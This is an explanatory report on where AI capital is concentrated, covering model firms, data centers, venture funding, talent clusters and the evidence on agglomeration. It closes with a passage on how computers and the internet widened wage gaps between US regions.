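# The geographic concentration of AI capital and the prospects of regions that own no compute or models

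## What AI capital is and where it is located

AI capital consists of the assets that produce artificial intelligence services: trained models and the firms that own them, the computers and buildings in which the models run, and the shares that entitle investors to the profits. The location of these assets matters, as the location of steelworks once did, because it affects which places receive the income. A steel town had the works, the payroll, the property tax and quite often the owner's home. In AI, the people who design a model, the machines that run it, the investors who profit from it and the customers who use it can all be in different states or countries, and each brings a different kind of income to its location.

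A small law office in Toledo, Ohio, might subscribe to a chatbot built by a firm with its head office in San Francisco. The lawyers' questions travel to a data center in, say, Virginia, and the answers come back in seconds. Any profit on the subscription belongs to the AI firm's shareholders, who may include a pension fund in Ontario. The lawyers draft contracts faster, and either they earn more or their clients pay less.

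That one purchase involves four layers: model firms, data centers, shares and use. Model firms employ researchers and engineers and own the models. Data centers supply compute, the computing power needed to train and run models, which comes mostly from specialized chips. Shares give their holders a claim on what is left after the firms have paid everyone else. Use is the work that ordinary businesses do with AI. It is not capital in the strict sense, since the Toledo office has access to the AI without owning it, but it is the only layer that many regions have.

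### Four terms from regional economics

Agglomeration is the gain in productivity that firms and workers get from being near many others like them. If a chip designer's employer in a hub closes, the designer can find a similar job nearby, and the new employer gets someone who already knows the trade. In a town with only one chip firm, the same designer has to move away or take up an occupation that doesn't use the skill. The effect is very strong in software, for reasons covered in the next section.

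A cluster is a place with an unusually large share of one industry's firms and specialists. The usual unit is the metro area, a city plus the surrounding counties whose residents commute to it. If a metro area has 2% of a country's workers and 20% of its watchmakers, it is a watchmaking cluster.

Elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a one percent change in another. Suppose that metro areas with 10% more software engineers pay each engineer about 0.5% more. The elasticity of pay with respect to the number of engineers is then about 0.05. Even this small elasticity implies a large pay gap between metro areas of very different sizes. A metro area with a hundred times as many engineers would pay each of them about 26% more, because 100 to the power 0.05 is roughly 1.26. The elasticity alone does not establish the cause, since having more engineers might raise pay,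 or high pay might attract engineers.

Economic rent is income above what is needed to keep an asset in use. If a manufacturer would sell a chip for $10,000, but scarcity lets it charge $30,000, the extra $20,000 is rent. That rent goes to the company's shareholders, who can live anywhere, whereas a data center technician's wage goes to someone who lives close enough to drive to the building.

### Firms and talent

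*Mapping the AI economy* (2025), by the Washington think tank Brookings, scores 195 American metro areas on 14 measures of AI activity under three headings: talent (the supply of people with AI skills), innovation (research and the facilities for it) and adoption (how much local organizations use AI). It sets the best-performing metro area on each measure at one and the worst at zero, then groups metro areas with similar profiles into six tiers.

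| Tier | Metro areas | Profile |
|---|---|---|
| Superstars | 2 | San Francisco and San Jose, dominant under all three headings |
| Star Hubs | 28 | Strong and balanced under all three |
| Emerging Centers | 14 | Top performance under two, with the other still developing |
| Focused Movers | 29 | Excellent under one, with foundations in the others |
| Nascent Adopters | 79 | Moderate throughout |
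| Others | 43 | Behind under several |

The two Superstars, which together make up the Bay Area, had 13% of the country's AI-related job postings and about 2% of its population. The 30 metro areas classed as Superstars or Star Hubs had 67% of the postings.

AI adoption is less geographically concentrated than AI talent and innovation. Nascent Adopters tend to lag on talent and innovation but still show a fair amount of AI use, and Brookings expects generative AI to spread more widely because it is inexpensive and easy for businesses to use. Brookings found that AI activity was beginning to spread beyond the coastal hubs, but only modestly. It recommends investment in local clusters and access to computing for Star Hubs and Emerging Centers. For the bottom two tiers, which include 122 of the 195 metro areas, it recommends AI literacy, demonstrations of practical uses and career pathways. This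 suggests that Brookings does not expect most American metro areas to become producers of AI any time soon.

Venture capital, the money that specialist funds invest in young private companies in exchange for shares, is far more geographically concentrated than job postings. AI companies worldwide raised $211 billion in 2025, half of all venture capital, according to *AI Investment Doubles to $211B as Bay Area Cements Role* (2026), which announced a count by the conference organizer HumanX and the startup database Crunchbase. Bay Area companies took about 60% of that money, $126 billion, in 22% of the deals, according to TechBriefly's *Mega deals dominate AI landscape with 163 billion in 2025* (2026), which reported on the same count. Worldwide, 233 companies with rounds of $100 million or more accounted for 77% of AI funding.

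US figures for 2025 are consistent with this. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2026) reports that California received roughly 60% of all US venture capital, including investment outside AI, or $191.2 billion. Texas ranked fourth among the states with $12.8 billion, much of it for defense and aerospace companies.

Bay Area companies raised $47.4 billion in venture capital in the last quarter of 2025, about half the national total, according to PitchBook-NVCA (2026), a quarterly report by the data firm PitchBook and the National Venture Capital Association. In the first quarter of 2026 they raised $221.1 billion out of $267.2 billion, or 83%. Five companies raised $195.6 billion that quarter, according to the same report: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; its rivals Anthropic and xAI; the driverless-car company Waymo; and the data-software company Databricks. OpenAI alone raised $122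 billion.

The second quarter is the latest for which PitchBook-NVCA (2026) break the money down by place:

| Place, April to June 2026 | Billions of dollars | Share of dollars | Deals | Share of deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bay Area | 98.6 | 69% | 761 | 21% |
| New York | 11.7 | 8% | 523 | 14% |
| Los Angeles | 8.9 | 6% | 228 | 6% |
| Boston | 5.1 | 4% | 202 | 6% |
| Austin | 1.5 | 1% | 100 | 3% |
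| Seattle | 1.5 | 1% | 85 | 2% |
| Philadelphia | 1.4 | 1% | 211 | 6% |
| Washington, DC | 1.0 | 1% | 97 | 3% |
| Miami | 0.8 | 1% | 100 | 3% |
| Denver | 0.6 | under 1% | 75 | 2% |
| All other cities | 12.7 | 9% | 1,271 | 35% |

A few companies account for most of the gap between 69% and 21%. Anthropic raised $65 billion in one round that quarter, and without that round the Bay Area's share of the dollars drops from 69% to about 43%. The lower figure is probably closer to the region's share of ordinary startup funding. *Ranking the top startup ecosystems of 2025* (Dowd, 2026) covers customers of Carta, a company that keeps share registers for startups. Those customers raised under $100 billion in all of 2025, and 41.3% of it went to the Bay Area, more than to the next seven markets combined.

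The Bay Area therefore accounts for a fifth of the deals, two fifths of ordinary startup funding and four fifths of the dollars in a record quarter. The last figure reflects the finances of OpenAI and Anthropic more than the state of American entrepreneurship, but the giant rounds matter most for who will own AI. PitchBook-NVCA also list the last known valuations, as of June 30, 2026, of 15 of the largest private venture-backed companies, most of them in AI. Ten had head offices in the Bay Area, and those ten made up about 94% of the group's combined value of roughly $2.5 trillion.

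Databases record a deal at the company's head office, wherever the company spends the money. Graham Brown, a partner at the New York venture firm Lerer Hippeau, told the monitor's readers that scarce specialists and computing costs were the main reasons so much capital goes to so few companies. Spending on computing pays for chips and electricity, little of which comes from San Francisco, so a good part of the billions in the table's Bay Area row leaves the region. The headline sums also overstate the new money, as investors had already committed $15 billion of Anthropic's $65 billion before the round.

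Startup funding outside the hubs has been uneven since the summer. Seattle-area startups raised $3.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, the most in at least a decade (Bishop, 2026, *Rocket fuel*). Two of the three companies behind the record, Stoke Space and Helion, work on rockets and nuclear fusion. In the same quarter, startups in North Carolina's Research Triangle, which has major universities and a long history of technology employers, raised $99 million, with an average deal of $3.4 million (Roeder, 2026, *Research Triangle venture capital drops to $99M in Q3*). At that rate, Triangle startups would need more than 150 years to raise as much as Anthropic did in its spring round.

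The investors are nearly as clustered as the companies. PitchBook's *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (2025) estimates that Bay Area funds received half of all the money committed to US venture funds over the past decade, and adds that smaller markets without local capital struggle to keep their best companies. But in 2026, for the first time in 20 years, New York overtook the Bay Area in the number of funds closed by emerging managers (investment firms early in their life), according to Robbins (2026), in *As AI swallows San Francisco, emerging VCs find refuge*. These funds are small, and New York already had capital of its own. First-time funds raised only about 4.5% of US venture fundraising in the first nine months of the year, according to NVCA.

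### Data centers

Data centers are concentrated in different places from venture investment. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) uses a commercial database of more than 12,960 data centers in 131 countries and identifies the county of each American one. Virginia and Texas stand out among the states for their number of facilities. Washington's metro area, which includes the data center districts of northern Virginia, received less than 1% of venture dollars in the spring of 2026.

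Data centers are also unevenly spread. Only 7.6% of US counties had one by 2020, up from 3.0% in 2005. The factors that attract them differ from those that attract researchers. The economists list power prices, spare capacity on the electricity grid, fiber-optic connections, delay in reaching users, land, climate, water, permits, taxes and the risk of disasters. They don't list a skilled local workforce, since a finished data center needs few permanent staff. Land prices reflect these advantages, with sites in Virginia, Phoenix and Chicago costing far more than sites in Iowa, Indiana or Minneapolis.

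Alvarez and colleagues found that two characteristics of a county strongly predict how much its data center business grew after 1995: its distance from the nearest junction of the long-haul fiber network and its share of the country's urban college population in 1980. The early internet's machines were near cables and educated cities, where the customers were. AI data centers may have less need to be near customers. No customer is waiting while a model is trained, and when an answer takes several seconds to compute, a few hundredths of a second of network delay make little difference. Developers of AI sites can then give more weight to power and speed of construction.

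A count of facilities also treats every building equally. Some are colocation data centers, whose owners rent space for other companies' equipment, and some of those occupy a few floors of an office block. A hyperscale data center, which a cloud or AI company builds for its own workloads, can draw as much power as a city. Power capacity, in megawatts, is a better measure for AI. According to the research group Epoch AI, the largest AI data center by power capacity operating in September 2026 was Colossus 2, which xAI built in the Memphis area. The venture capital table includes Memphis under "all other cities", which together received $12.7 billion in 1,271 deals.

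The machines are in Memphis, most of the head offices are in San Francisco, the subscription is in Toledo, and the shares can be held in any brokerage account. Whether a region without AI firms should want a data center, a research laboratory, a stock portfolio or lawyers who use chatbots well depends on how much income each of these layers brings to local residents.

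## Why software and semiconductor firms cluster in a few metros

Software firms crowd into a few expensive metro areas, even though they need no coalfield or harbor and can send their product anywhere at almost no cost. From 2015 to 2018, the Bay Area had 2.5% of the US population, 18.4% of new patents and 48.1% of venture capital, according to *Tech Clusters* (Kerr and Robert-Nicoud, 2020). Places outside metro areas had 20.7% of the population and received 0.3% of the venture capital. Invention has become more concentrated even as communication has become cheaper. An index of the concentration of patenting relative to population rose from 0.002 in the late 1970s to 0.028 in 2018.

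AI firms are the latest to cluster in a few metros, mostly for reasons older than AI. The English economist Alfred Marshall set out several of these reasons in 1890, with the factory towns of Victorian England in mind.

### What holds a cluster together

A large local job market protects specialists whose employer closes and helps companies hire. In a hub, a chip company that needs an engineer to test memory circuits can hire one within weeks, because several people nearby already do that work. In a small city, it has to persuade someone to move or accept a less suitable candidate. The magazine essay *Clusters rule everything around me* (Works in Progress, 2020) adds that many specialists have partners who are also specialists, and that these couples look for a city with enough jobs for both, a factor economists often leave out.

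The same reasoning applies to suppliers and investors. Two hundred startups can keep a chip-testing laboratory or a patent lawyer busy where one could not, so each gets the service cheaply and nearby. Venture capitalists sit on the boards of the companies they fund and like to see founders often. Bay Area firms manage about half of the money in US venture funds, so a founder there can pitch to a dozen of them in a week without flying.

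Knowledge also passes between people who meet. Marshall wrote that in an industrial district the mysteries of the trade are "as it were in the air". In software this means knowing which approaches a rival tried and dropped, which never appear in a paper. Much of this knowledge spreads when people change jobs. California does not enforce non-compete agreements, contracts that stop a departing employee from joining a rival, and Works in Progress gives this as one reason why software grew up around San Francisco rather than Boston. An employer may resent losing an engineer, but other firms in the region gain.

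New firms also tend to start near old ones, because people who leave a company to found another usually stay in the same city, where they know whom to hire and where their families live. The economist Steven Klepper argued, in *The origin and growth of industry clusters* (2010), that such spin-offs built the car industry in Detroit and the semiconductor industry in Silicon Valley. On his account, people learn how to run a good company by working at one, so the best firms produce more and better spin-offs. A city that happens to have an outstanding early firm can therefore end up with much of the industry.

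Klepper's explanation of clusters does not require agglomeration benefits. Detroit's carmakers may have done well because of what their founders learned at earlier carmakers, and gained nothing from being near competitors. If Klepper is right, a region that wants a cluster will achieve little by attracting twenty ordinary firms, and one excellent firm might be enough.

High rents and wages push some work out of these hubs. Works in Progress put the rent that founders pay in Silicon Valley or Manhattan at three times the national average. Employers there have to pay more to make up for it, and they also bid against each other for the same people. Firms usually keep only the work that benefits from being in the hub, such as research and product design, and move customer support and accounting to cheaper cities. More work leaves as it becomes routine. Building a website once took specialists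 who wrote the code by hand, but small design firms all over the country now do it with standard tools.

### How large the gain is

The best-known measurement of the gain from clustering comes from *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2021), published in the *American Economic Review*. Enrico Moretti, an economist at Berkeley, used US patent records from 1971 to 2007 to follow 109,846 inventors. They were the most prolific tenth, who patent often enough to be tracked from year to year. He divided the country into 179 cities with their surrounding areas and patents into five research fields, and counted each field in each city as one cluster. He assigned inventors to cities by home address and split credit for a shared patent equally among its inventors.

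The ten largest clusters had 69% of all inventors in computer science, 77% in semiconductors, and 59% in biology and chemistry. In 2007 the Bay Area alone had 26.1% of computer science inventors, about 867 times as many as Gainesville, Florida, the median city. In semiconductors, the median city had no inventors.

Better inventors may prefer large clusters, which would bias a comparison between inventors in large and small ones. Moretti therefore compared each inventor with the same inventor in other years, as she moved or as the cluster around her grew or shrank. He also controlled for her employer, anything that affected the whole city in a given year, and nationwide trends in her field. He found that an inventor whose cluster is 10% larger produces roughly 0.66% more patents a year, an elasticity of about 0.066.

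At this elasticity, a computer scientist would produce about 56% more patents in the Bay Area than in Gainesville (867 to the power 0.066 is 1.56). If patents were all that mattered, an employer could pay up to 56% more per inventor in the Bay Area without raising its cost per patent.

Moretti also studied a cluster that shrank for reasons unconnected with the local economy. In 1996, Kodak, which made camera film, employed about half of the inventors in Rochester, New York. Digital photography then destroyed the demand for film. Kodak's inventors in Rochester fell from 1,254 at their peak to 204 in 2007, and the city's whole high-tech cluster shrank by about half. Moretti found that the output of Rochester inventors who worked neither for Kodak nor in photography fell 20.6% between 1996 and 2007, relative to that of inventors in other cities. He followed the same people throughout, including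 those who left Rochester.

That is more than the elasticity can explain. When a cluster halves, an elasticity of 0.066 implies a loss of about 4.5% for each inventor who remains. A cruder comparison of Rochester's average inventor each year with the average elsewhere gives a loss of 6.4%, which is closer to that estimate. Something else may have hurt Rochester's inventors in those years. Moretti got similar results in the cruder comparison after leaving out Xerox, another troubled local employer, but he writes that the episode is "by no means direct proof" of spillovers.

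The main estimate has since run into more serious trouble. Wiebe (2026), in a comment that the *American Economic Review* published under the same title, re-examined the two checks on which Moretti relied to show cause and effect:

- **Inventors who move.** Moretti tracked inventors' patents before and after a move. If output rises only afterwards, the new city is a likelier cause than the inventor's own promise. Wiebe showed that the model did not use the change in cluster size that came with the move. His corrected version shows no effect.
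- **Growth elsewhere.** A local subsidy could raise both the size of a cluster and its output. To get around this, Moretti predicted each cluster's size from the hiring of its firms in other cities. A coding error made the program calculate changes from one city to the next instead of changes over time within a city. After the correction, the effect is no longer statistically significant.

Clusters may still be useful even though the corrected tests show no effect. Wiebe points out that wrongly recorded moves could hide a real gain. In an appendix, he also finds that patents from larger clusters receive fewer citations each, perhaps because big companies file some of them only for use in lawsuits. Cluster size still correlates with output, at 0.0588 in his cleaned-up data, and the correlation is much stronger in the largest quarter of clusters (0.143) than in the smallest (0.019). *Moretti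 replication published in AER*, his plain-language account, lists ten problems, none specific to the Rochester test, although that test uses the same data.

*Marshall meets Bartik* (Murata and Nakajima, 2026) provides newer evidence for a causal effect. It uses differences in state income taxes to predict where top inventors would move between 1977 and 2009, then examines the patents of people already living there. When New Jersey raises its top tax rate, for example, some of its best inventors leave, and a few move to Santa Clara for reasons unrelated to Santa Clara's own prospects. One additional top inventor raised local patenting by 6%. The gain was 4% among inventors who had neither worked with the newcomer nor shared an employer, which is the closest thing to a measurement of Marshall's knowledge "in the air."

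The 6% must be an average that mostly reflects places where a star rarely arrives, because the Santa Clara area received about 22 top inventors a year and a 6% gain from each would be implausible. The data also stop in 2009, before modern AI. Given the evidence and Wiebe's corrections, inventors probably gain from being near other inventors, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

The effect of cluster size on inventors' output matters for national policy. For example, suppose a country has 100 inventors in two cities, and each inventor's output equals the size of the local cluster raised to the power 0.066.

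| City | Output per inventor | Output of the city |
|---|---|---|
| Even split: each city has 50 inventors | 1.295 | 64.7 |
| Uneven split: the city with 90 inventors | 1.346 | 121.1 |
| Uneven split: the city with 10 inventors | 1.164 | 11.6 |

The even split produces 129.5 units in total and the uneven split 132.8, about 2.5% more. Compared with the even split, inventors are 4% more productive in the large city and 10% less productive in the small one. The small city also has 40 fewer inventors, so its total output is 82% lower. Concentration can therefore raise national output while hurting the smaller city. If the true elasticity is zero, concentration moves output from the small city to the large one without raising the national total.

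Moretti did the same calculation for the whole country and found that spreading inventors evenly would reduce the number of US patents by about 11%. Computer scientists in the Bay Area would become 22.8% less productive and those in Memphis 23.4% more productive. With the steeper elasticities that Wiebe found in large clusters, the national loss would be about 24%, or less after an adjustment for patent quality. All of these figures assume that larger clusters make inventors more productive, which is disputed.

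Moretti's estimates also imply that a single firm can matter much more in a modest cluster than in a big one. He estimated that Microsoft's presence made computer scientists at other Seattle companies 8.06% more productive. The effect of Cisco, a large maker of networking equipment, was only 0.2% in the Bay Area. Microsoft began in Albuquerque, where its main customers were, and moved to the Seattle area in 1979 because its founders wanted to live near their families. At the time, Albuquerque had the more developed software sector.

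### Silicon Valley, Route 128 and the chip plants

Silicon Valley began with a similar accident. William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, left the East Coast and opened a semiconductor laboratory in Mountain View in 1956, near his mother's home in Palo Alto. He was a difficult manager, and in 1957 eight of his staff left to found Fairchild Semiconductor nearby, with money from a New York company. The Air Force and NASA bought many of the early chips.

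Fairchild then became the kind of parent firm that Klepper described. Two of the eight, Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore, left in 1968 to found Intel. Another group left the next year to start AMD. Eugene Kleiner, also one of the eight, co-founded the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins in 1972, so former Fairchild employees became investors as well as competitors. By then an engineer unhappy at one chip company could find a job at another without moving house.

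In the early 1970s Boston looked at least as promising as Silicon Valley. It had a large group of electronics and computer firms along Route 128, the highway around the city, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was close by. These firms led the market for minicomputers, which were about the size of a cabinet and cheaper than mainframes. In the 1980s customers switched to personal computers and workstations, and most of the minicomputer makers never recovered. Between 1975 and 1990 Silicon Valley's technology companies created about three times as many jobs as those along Route 128.

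AnnaLee Saxenian's *Regional Advantage* (1994) compares Silicon Valley with Route 128 in Massachusetts. In her account, Route 128's companies did nearly everything in-house. Digital Equipment, the largest, designed its own chips, disk drives and software, and expected employees to stay for their whole careers. Silicon Valley's firms specialized and bought parts from one another, and their engineers changed jobs often and discussed work with friends at rival companies. When the technology changed, a Silicon Valley engineer with a new idea could leave and start a company using existing suppliers, while a Route 128 engineer had to persuade management to pursue it.

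Two regions are too few to settle the matter. They also had different non-compete laws and main products, and a region of minicomputer makers might have suffered in the 1980s whatever its habits. Route 128's decline was also relative. Kerr and Robert-Nicoud still rank Boston and San Francisco as the two extreme US tech clusters. Boston had 1.6% of the population and received 10.5% of US venture capital in 2015 to 2018. Its share was 4% in the spring of 2026, when giant AI rounds dominated the totals.

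Silicon Valley was losing its factories while it pulled ahead of Boston. Early chip companies designed and made chips in the same place because designers needed constant advice from the people who ran the production line. Around 1980, the researchers Carver Mead and Lynn Conway popularized simplified design rules that let an engineer lay out a chip without knowing the details of the plant. A company could then send a finished design to a plant elsewhere as a computer file describing the shape of each layer. In 1987, Morris Chang founded TSMC in Hsinchu, Taiwan, with government support, to manufacture chips that other companies had designed. Nvidia, founded in Silicon Valley in 1993, has never owned a chip plant, and AMD split off its plants in 2009.

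Design stayed because the forces described above still acted on designers, who learn from each other and change employers. Cheaper land and engineers mattered more for plants, which compete on cost, yield and scale, and a modern plant costs many billions of dollars. This fits Moretti's finding that the Bay Area still had 25.2% of US semiconductor inventors twenty years after TSMC was founded. Chipmaking also depends on specialists and suppliers, so the plants formed a new cluster around Hsinchu. Governments elsewhere have since used subsidies to try to draw work away from it.

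### Whether AI labs and data centers repeat the split

The division of labor in AI looks much like that between chip design and manufacturing. A researcher in San Francisco sends training code over a network to a data center she may never visit. Work that depends on conversation stays in the hub, while data centers go where land and electricity are available. The distance does no harm because a standard connection links the two sites, as the design file does in chipmaking.

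The comparison is less encouraging for regions that host data centers. Hsinchu got tens of thousands of engineering jobs and a head office, and suppliers moved in next to its chip plants. The people who run those plants also learn how to make the next generation of chips. A data center has a small permanent staff and depends mostly on equipment designed elsewhere, including the new chips installed when the owner upgrades.

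Hyperscale data centers also usually belong to companies based in another state. TSMC could grow from a contractor into one of the world's most valuable companies because it was an independent firm with skills its customers lacked. A data center gives the surrounding county no comparable skill to sell. A very large district, such as northern Virginia's, may support specialist builders and electricians who can win work elsewhere. They form a real cluster in construction and power engineering, but they are unlikely to found an AI lab.

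### Where AI specialists and founders are now

A new technology could in principle have moved the center again. Kerr and Robert-Nicoud note that America's leading tech clusters have shifted with each wave of technology, from textiles in Lowell, Massachusetts, to steel in Cleveland and cars in Detroit. Writing in 2020, they thought AI's rapid growth in Toronto might show the limits of Silicon Valley's hold. Works in Progress suggested new industries may even favor smaller cities, where engineers and financiers have fewer distractions.

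So far AI has strengthened the Bay Area's position as the center of the tech industry. CBRE's *Bay Area's AI Job Growth Offsets Broader Tech Pullback* (2026), a summary of the property company's annual survey of tech workers, counts nearly 99,000 workers with AI skills in the Bay Area and nearly 68,000 in the New York area. The Bay Area added more than 20,000 AI jobs in a year. Toronto is still among the five leading markets in CBRE's *Rapid Growth of AI-Related Jobs Strengthens Top North American Markets* (2026), along with Seattle and Washington, DC. According to GlobeSt's *Tech leasing rebounds in gateway cities as AI reshapes demand* (2026), 80% of the $578 billion that US-based AI startups raised between 2020 and early 2026 went to the Bay Area.

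Ordinary tech work has meanwhile been leaving the Bay Area. According to The Next Web's *New York has more tech workers than San Francisco*, New York had 394,300 tech workers in 2025 and the Bay Area had 375,730, which gave New York its first lead in the 13 years of CBRE's survey. Since 2022, New York had gained 30,640 tech jobs and the Bay Area had lost 23,900. About 26% of the Bay Area's tech workers have AI skills, compared with 17% of New York's. The theory predicts that an expensive hub will keep the newest work and lose the rest, although layoffs after the pandemic hiring boom probably explain part of the Bay Area's loss.

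Founders' choices are better evidence of where people want to work than employees' choices, since founders choose where to live before they have an office. *SF is back, and the data shows tech never really left*, by the venture firm SignalFire, reports the Bay Area's share of each batch of new companies funded by Y Combinator. That share fell steadily from 2013, then began to rebound in 2022 and reached more than half of the winter 2023 batch. Founders had just spent two years learning that they could work from anywhere, and many still chose the most expensive option. Y Combinator was returning to in-person programs at the time, which may account for some of the rebound. SignalFire (2025) later reported that Texas, a favorite destination during the pandemic, was losing startup talent.

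The pattern also holds outside the United States. Nearly half of all private AI companies in the world's 25 largest markets are in the Bay Area, New York or London, according to a study by the property company Cushman & Wakefield, reported in CoStar News' *The world's AI gateway cities* (2026). According to *Code, Capital, and Clusters* (2026), British AI firms are strongly concentrated in London, and market forces alone are unlikely to change this.

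The movement of workers between employers also favors places that already have AI firms. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses about 535 million employment records to trace AI workers' moves between firms from 2010 to 2022. The top tenth of firms made 55.8% of the AI hires in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. The five American firms at the center of the network were Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple, all headquartered in the Bay Area or the Seattle area. In Europe the top five were Accenture, Capgemini, Airbus, Siemens and Volkswagen, headquartered in five different cities.

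AI hiring was still less concentrated than other hiring, where the top tenth of firms accounted for about 83%. The leading firms also changed more often. In the United States, 72.6% of the firms at the core of the AI network stayed there from one year to the next, compared with 90.5% in the rest of the labor market. For a region with only one AI employer, that turnover is a risk like the one Rochester faced with Kodak. The Bay Area can lose a leading firm and keep its workers, since other local firms will hire them.

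AI employers appear to have favored the office over remote work, which was expected to loosen these ties. Works in Progress, writing in the middle of the pandemic, doubted that it would, partly because a company that sends its staff home counts only its own losses, not the startups that its employees would have founded with people they met in town. CoStar News' *AI surge buoys offices for now* (2025) reports CBRE's finding that AI jobs are mostly in-office. *AI is now nearly half of US tech office demand* (Dina, 2026) reports that by the summer of 2026, AI firms accounted for 46% of the office space that US tech companies were seeking, with a quarter of it in a single San Francisco district.

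Property companies have an interest in this story, and counts of workers and offices show where AI is but not whether it has to be there. High costs may also restrain AI labs less than they restrained earlier companies. If a lab spends 90% of its budget on computing and San Francisco raises its other costs by 50%, its total costs rise by only 5%, which a slight advantage in hiring could justify. For a company that spends most of its budget on salaries, total costs would rise by nearly the full 50%.

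New York's growth suggests that tech workers also cluster near customers. *New York added 30,640 tech workers in 3 years, surpassing San Francisco* (Estrada, 2026) attributes part of that growth to Wall Street's demand for AI talent. Banks want specialists who understand trading and can sit with the traders, so AI jobs in New York have grown around banks rather than laboratories. Other places with a strong industry could attract AI workers in the same way, though in smaller numbers.

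## How computers and the internet widened gaps between regions

Inventors and software engineers are a small part of any workforce, so a country can have a few crowded tech clusters while its poorer regions still catch up with its richer ones. That happened in the United States for about a century. Economists call this catching up convergence, and a widening gap divergence. In *Why Has Regional Income Convergence in the U.S. Declined?*, Ganong and Shoag (2017) estimate that income per person converged across states at 1.8% a year from 1880 to 1980. At that rate, the gap between a rich state and a poor one halves in about 38 years, and about a sixth of it remains after a century.

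Convergence then slowed. By Ganong and Shoag's estimates, a poorer state closed nearly half of its income gap between 1940 and 1960, but only about a fifth between 1990 and 2010. In the years just before the 2008 recession there was almost no convergence. Giannone (2017), in *Skill-Biased Technical Change and Regional Convergence*, found that wages in poorer cities caught up at about 1.4% a year between 1940 and 1980 but not at all between 1980 and 2010.

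Ganong and Shoag calculate that convergence also accounted for 34% of the fall in the inequality of men's hourly wages between 1940 and 1980, and that the rise in inequality from 1980 to 2010 would have been 8% smaller if convergence had continued at the same pace.

Inequality between US regions began rising around 1980, as it had in an earlier phase that Kemeny and Storper trace to the mid-19th century. The later rise began just as offices were buying computers and rich states were tightening their rules on new building. Economists have used each of these changes to explain it.

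### Cheaper computers and dense cities

Information and communication technology (ICT) covers computers, software, networks and the internet. Its price has fallen steeply since 1980, by about as much in Manhattan as in rural Nebraska. It is not obvious why a price cut available to everyone should widen the gap between the two places.

*Urban-Biased Growth* (Eckert, Ganapati and Walsh, 2020) compares pay across the United States using tax records that cover nearly every private employer outside farming. It divides the mainland into 722 commuting zones, which resemble metro areas but also cover rural land, ranks them by population density, and splits them into ten groups with equal populations. The densest group, New York and Chicago, has about 2,300 people per square mile, and the sparsest has about 10. In 1980, workers in the densest group earned 32% more on average than workers in the sparsest.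 In 2015, they earned 71% more.

The wage-density elasticity is the percentage difference in average wages that goes with a 1% difference in density. The figures for the two extreme groups imply an elasticity of about 0.05 in 1980 and 0.10 in 2015. To see what this means in dollars, suppose that the sparsest zones pay $40,000 in both years:

| Zone | Average wage at the 1980 elasticity | Average wage at the 2015 elasticity |
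|---|---|---|
| Sparsest, 10 people per square mile | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Ten times as dense | $45,000 | $50,200 |
| New York and Chicago, 230 times as dense | $52,800 | $68,400 |

Almost none of this widening took place between 1950 and 1980, and almost all of it since then comes from one sector, which Eckert and colleagues call business services. The sector includes finance, law, consulting, software and the management of companies. It employed 20% of workers in 1980 and 26% in 2015. Business-services workers in the densest zones earned 40% more than those in the sparsest in 1980, and 117% more in 2015. In other sectors, the relationship between wages and density hardly changed. Doctors' pay, for example, grew at much the same rate everywhere.

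Workplaces with at least 100 employees account for more than two-thirds of the widening within business services. Business services also bought nearly three times as much ICT per worker in 2015 as any other sector. The growing share of graduates in dense cities explains only about 30% of the widening. Most college-educated workers work outside business services, and their wages did not grow faster in dense cities.

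Eckert and colleagues propose an explanation based on firm size. A bank with 5,000 employees spends more on software per employee than a bank with 50, because a large firm has more uses for a shared system. Large service firms are mostly in dense cities, where expensive land and staff raise the cost of starting a firm and only fairly big firms recover it. When the price of ICT falls, those firms save the most. Their profits rise, so they expand and new firms open nearby. They compete for local workers, and wages rise until a new firm can again only just cover its starting costs.

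In the simplest version of the model, the rise in a place's wages depends on one ratio, the amount its firms pay for ICT divided by the amount they pay in wages. Write this ratio as Λ. Then:

percentage rise in wages = Λ × percentage fall in the ICT price + (1 + Λ) × percentage rise in demand

Suppose firms in a big city spend $20 on ICT for every $100 of wages, and firms in a small town spend $5. If ICT becomes 10% cheaper, the first part of the formula raises wages by 2% in the city and 0.5% in the town. The second part, which comes from growing demand across the country, also raises wages slightly more in the city.

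Higher wages in dense cities could cancel this effect, because if firms cannot easily replace staff with machines, wages take up a larger share of their costs and ICT a smaller one. To find out which force is stronger, Eckert and colleagues fitted the model so that it reproduces actual wages and employment in each zone in 1980 and 2015. They assigned whatever firm size and ICT prices could not explain to separate terms for how productive and how pleasant each place is. They then held those terms at their 1980 values and let only the price of ICT fall, as it had in reality.

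In their October 2025 revision, Eckert and colleagues report that falling ICT prices account for about 75% of the increase in the wage-density gradient. At that share, cheaper ICT alone would have raised the New York and Chicago pay in the table from $52,800 to about $64,000, compared with the actual rise to $68,400.

The 75% estimate depends heavily on the assumption that firms use more ICT per worker because they are large. When the economists removed this assumption, the same fall in prices produced almost no widening. They support the assumption with a 2013 survey of 45,000 firms, in which larger service firms spent more on ICT per worker. But one year of data does not show whether size leads firms to buy software or software helps firms grow.

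### The internet and county wages

Many people expected the internet to help remote places most, by letting them reach distant customers and suppliers cheaply. This hope is best known as "the death of distance", after Frances Cairncross's book *The Death of Distance* (1997). Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein tested this expectation in *The Internet and Local Wages* (2009) by comparing wage growth across US counties between 1995, when hardly any firms used the internet, and 2000, when many had invested heavily in it.

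The economists used data from nearly 87,000 companies with more than 100 employees, according to CFI.co's *What has the Internet Done for the Economy?* (2012). They left out email and web browsing, which firms in sparsely populated areas had readily adopted, and measured more advanced uses that needed skilled staff to install and run.

Across all counties, wages grew only slightly faster where firms used the advanced internet more. The link was strong only in 163 counties that in 1990 already had more than 150,000 residents and ranked in the top quarter for income, education and the presence of ICT-intensive industries. Wages in these counties rose 28% in five years, compared with 20% in other counties. Forman and colleagues estimate that the advanced internet explains over half of the difference. Elsewhere they found no relationship between internet investment and wages. In the published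 version of the study (2012), they call it a puzzle that the internet is widespread but its economic payoffs are not.

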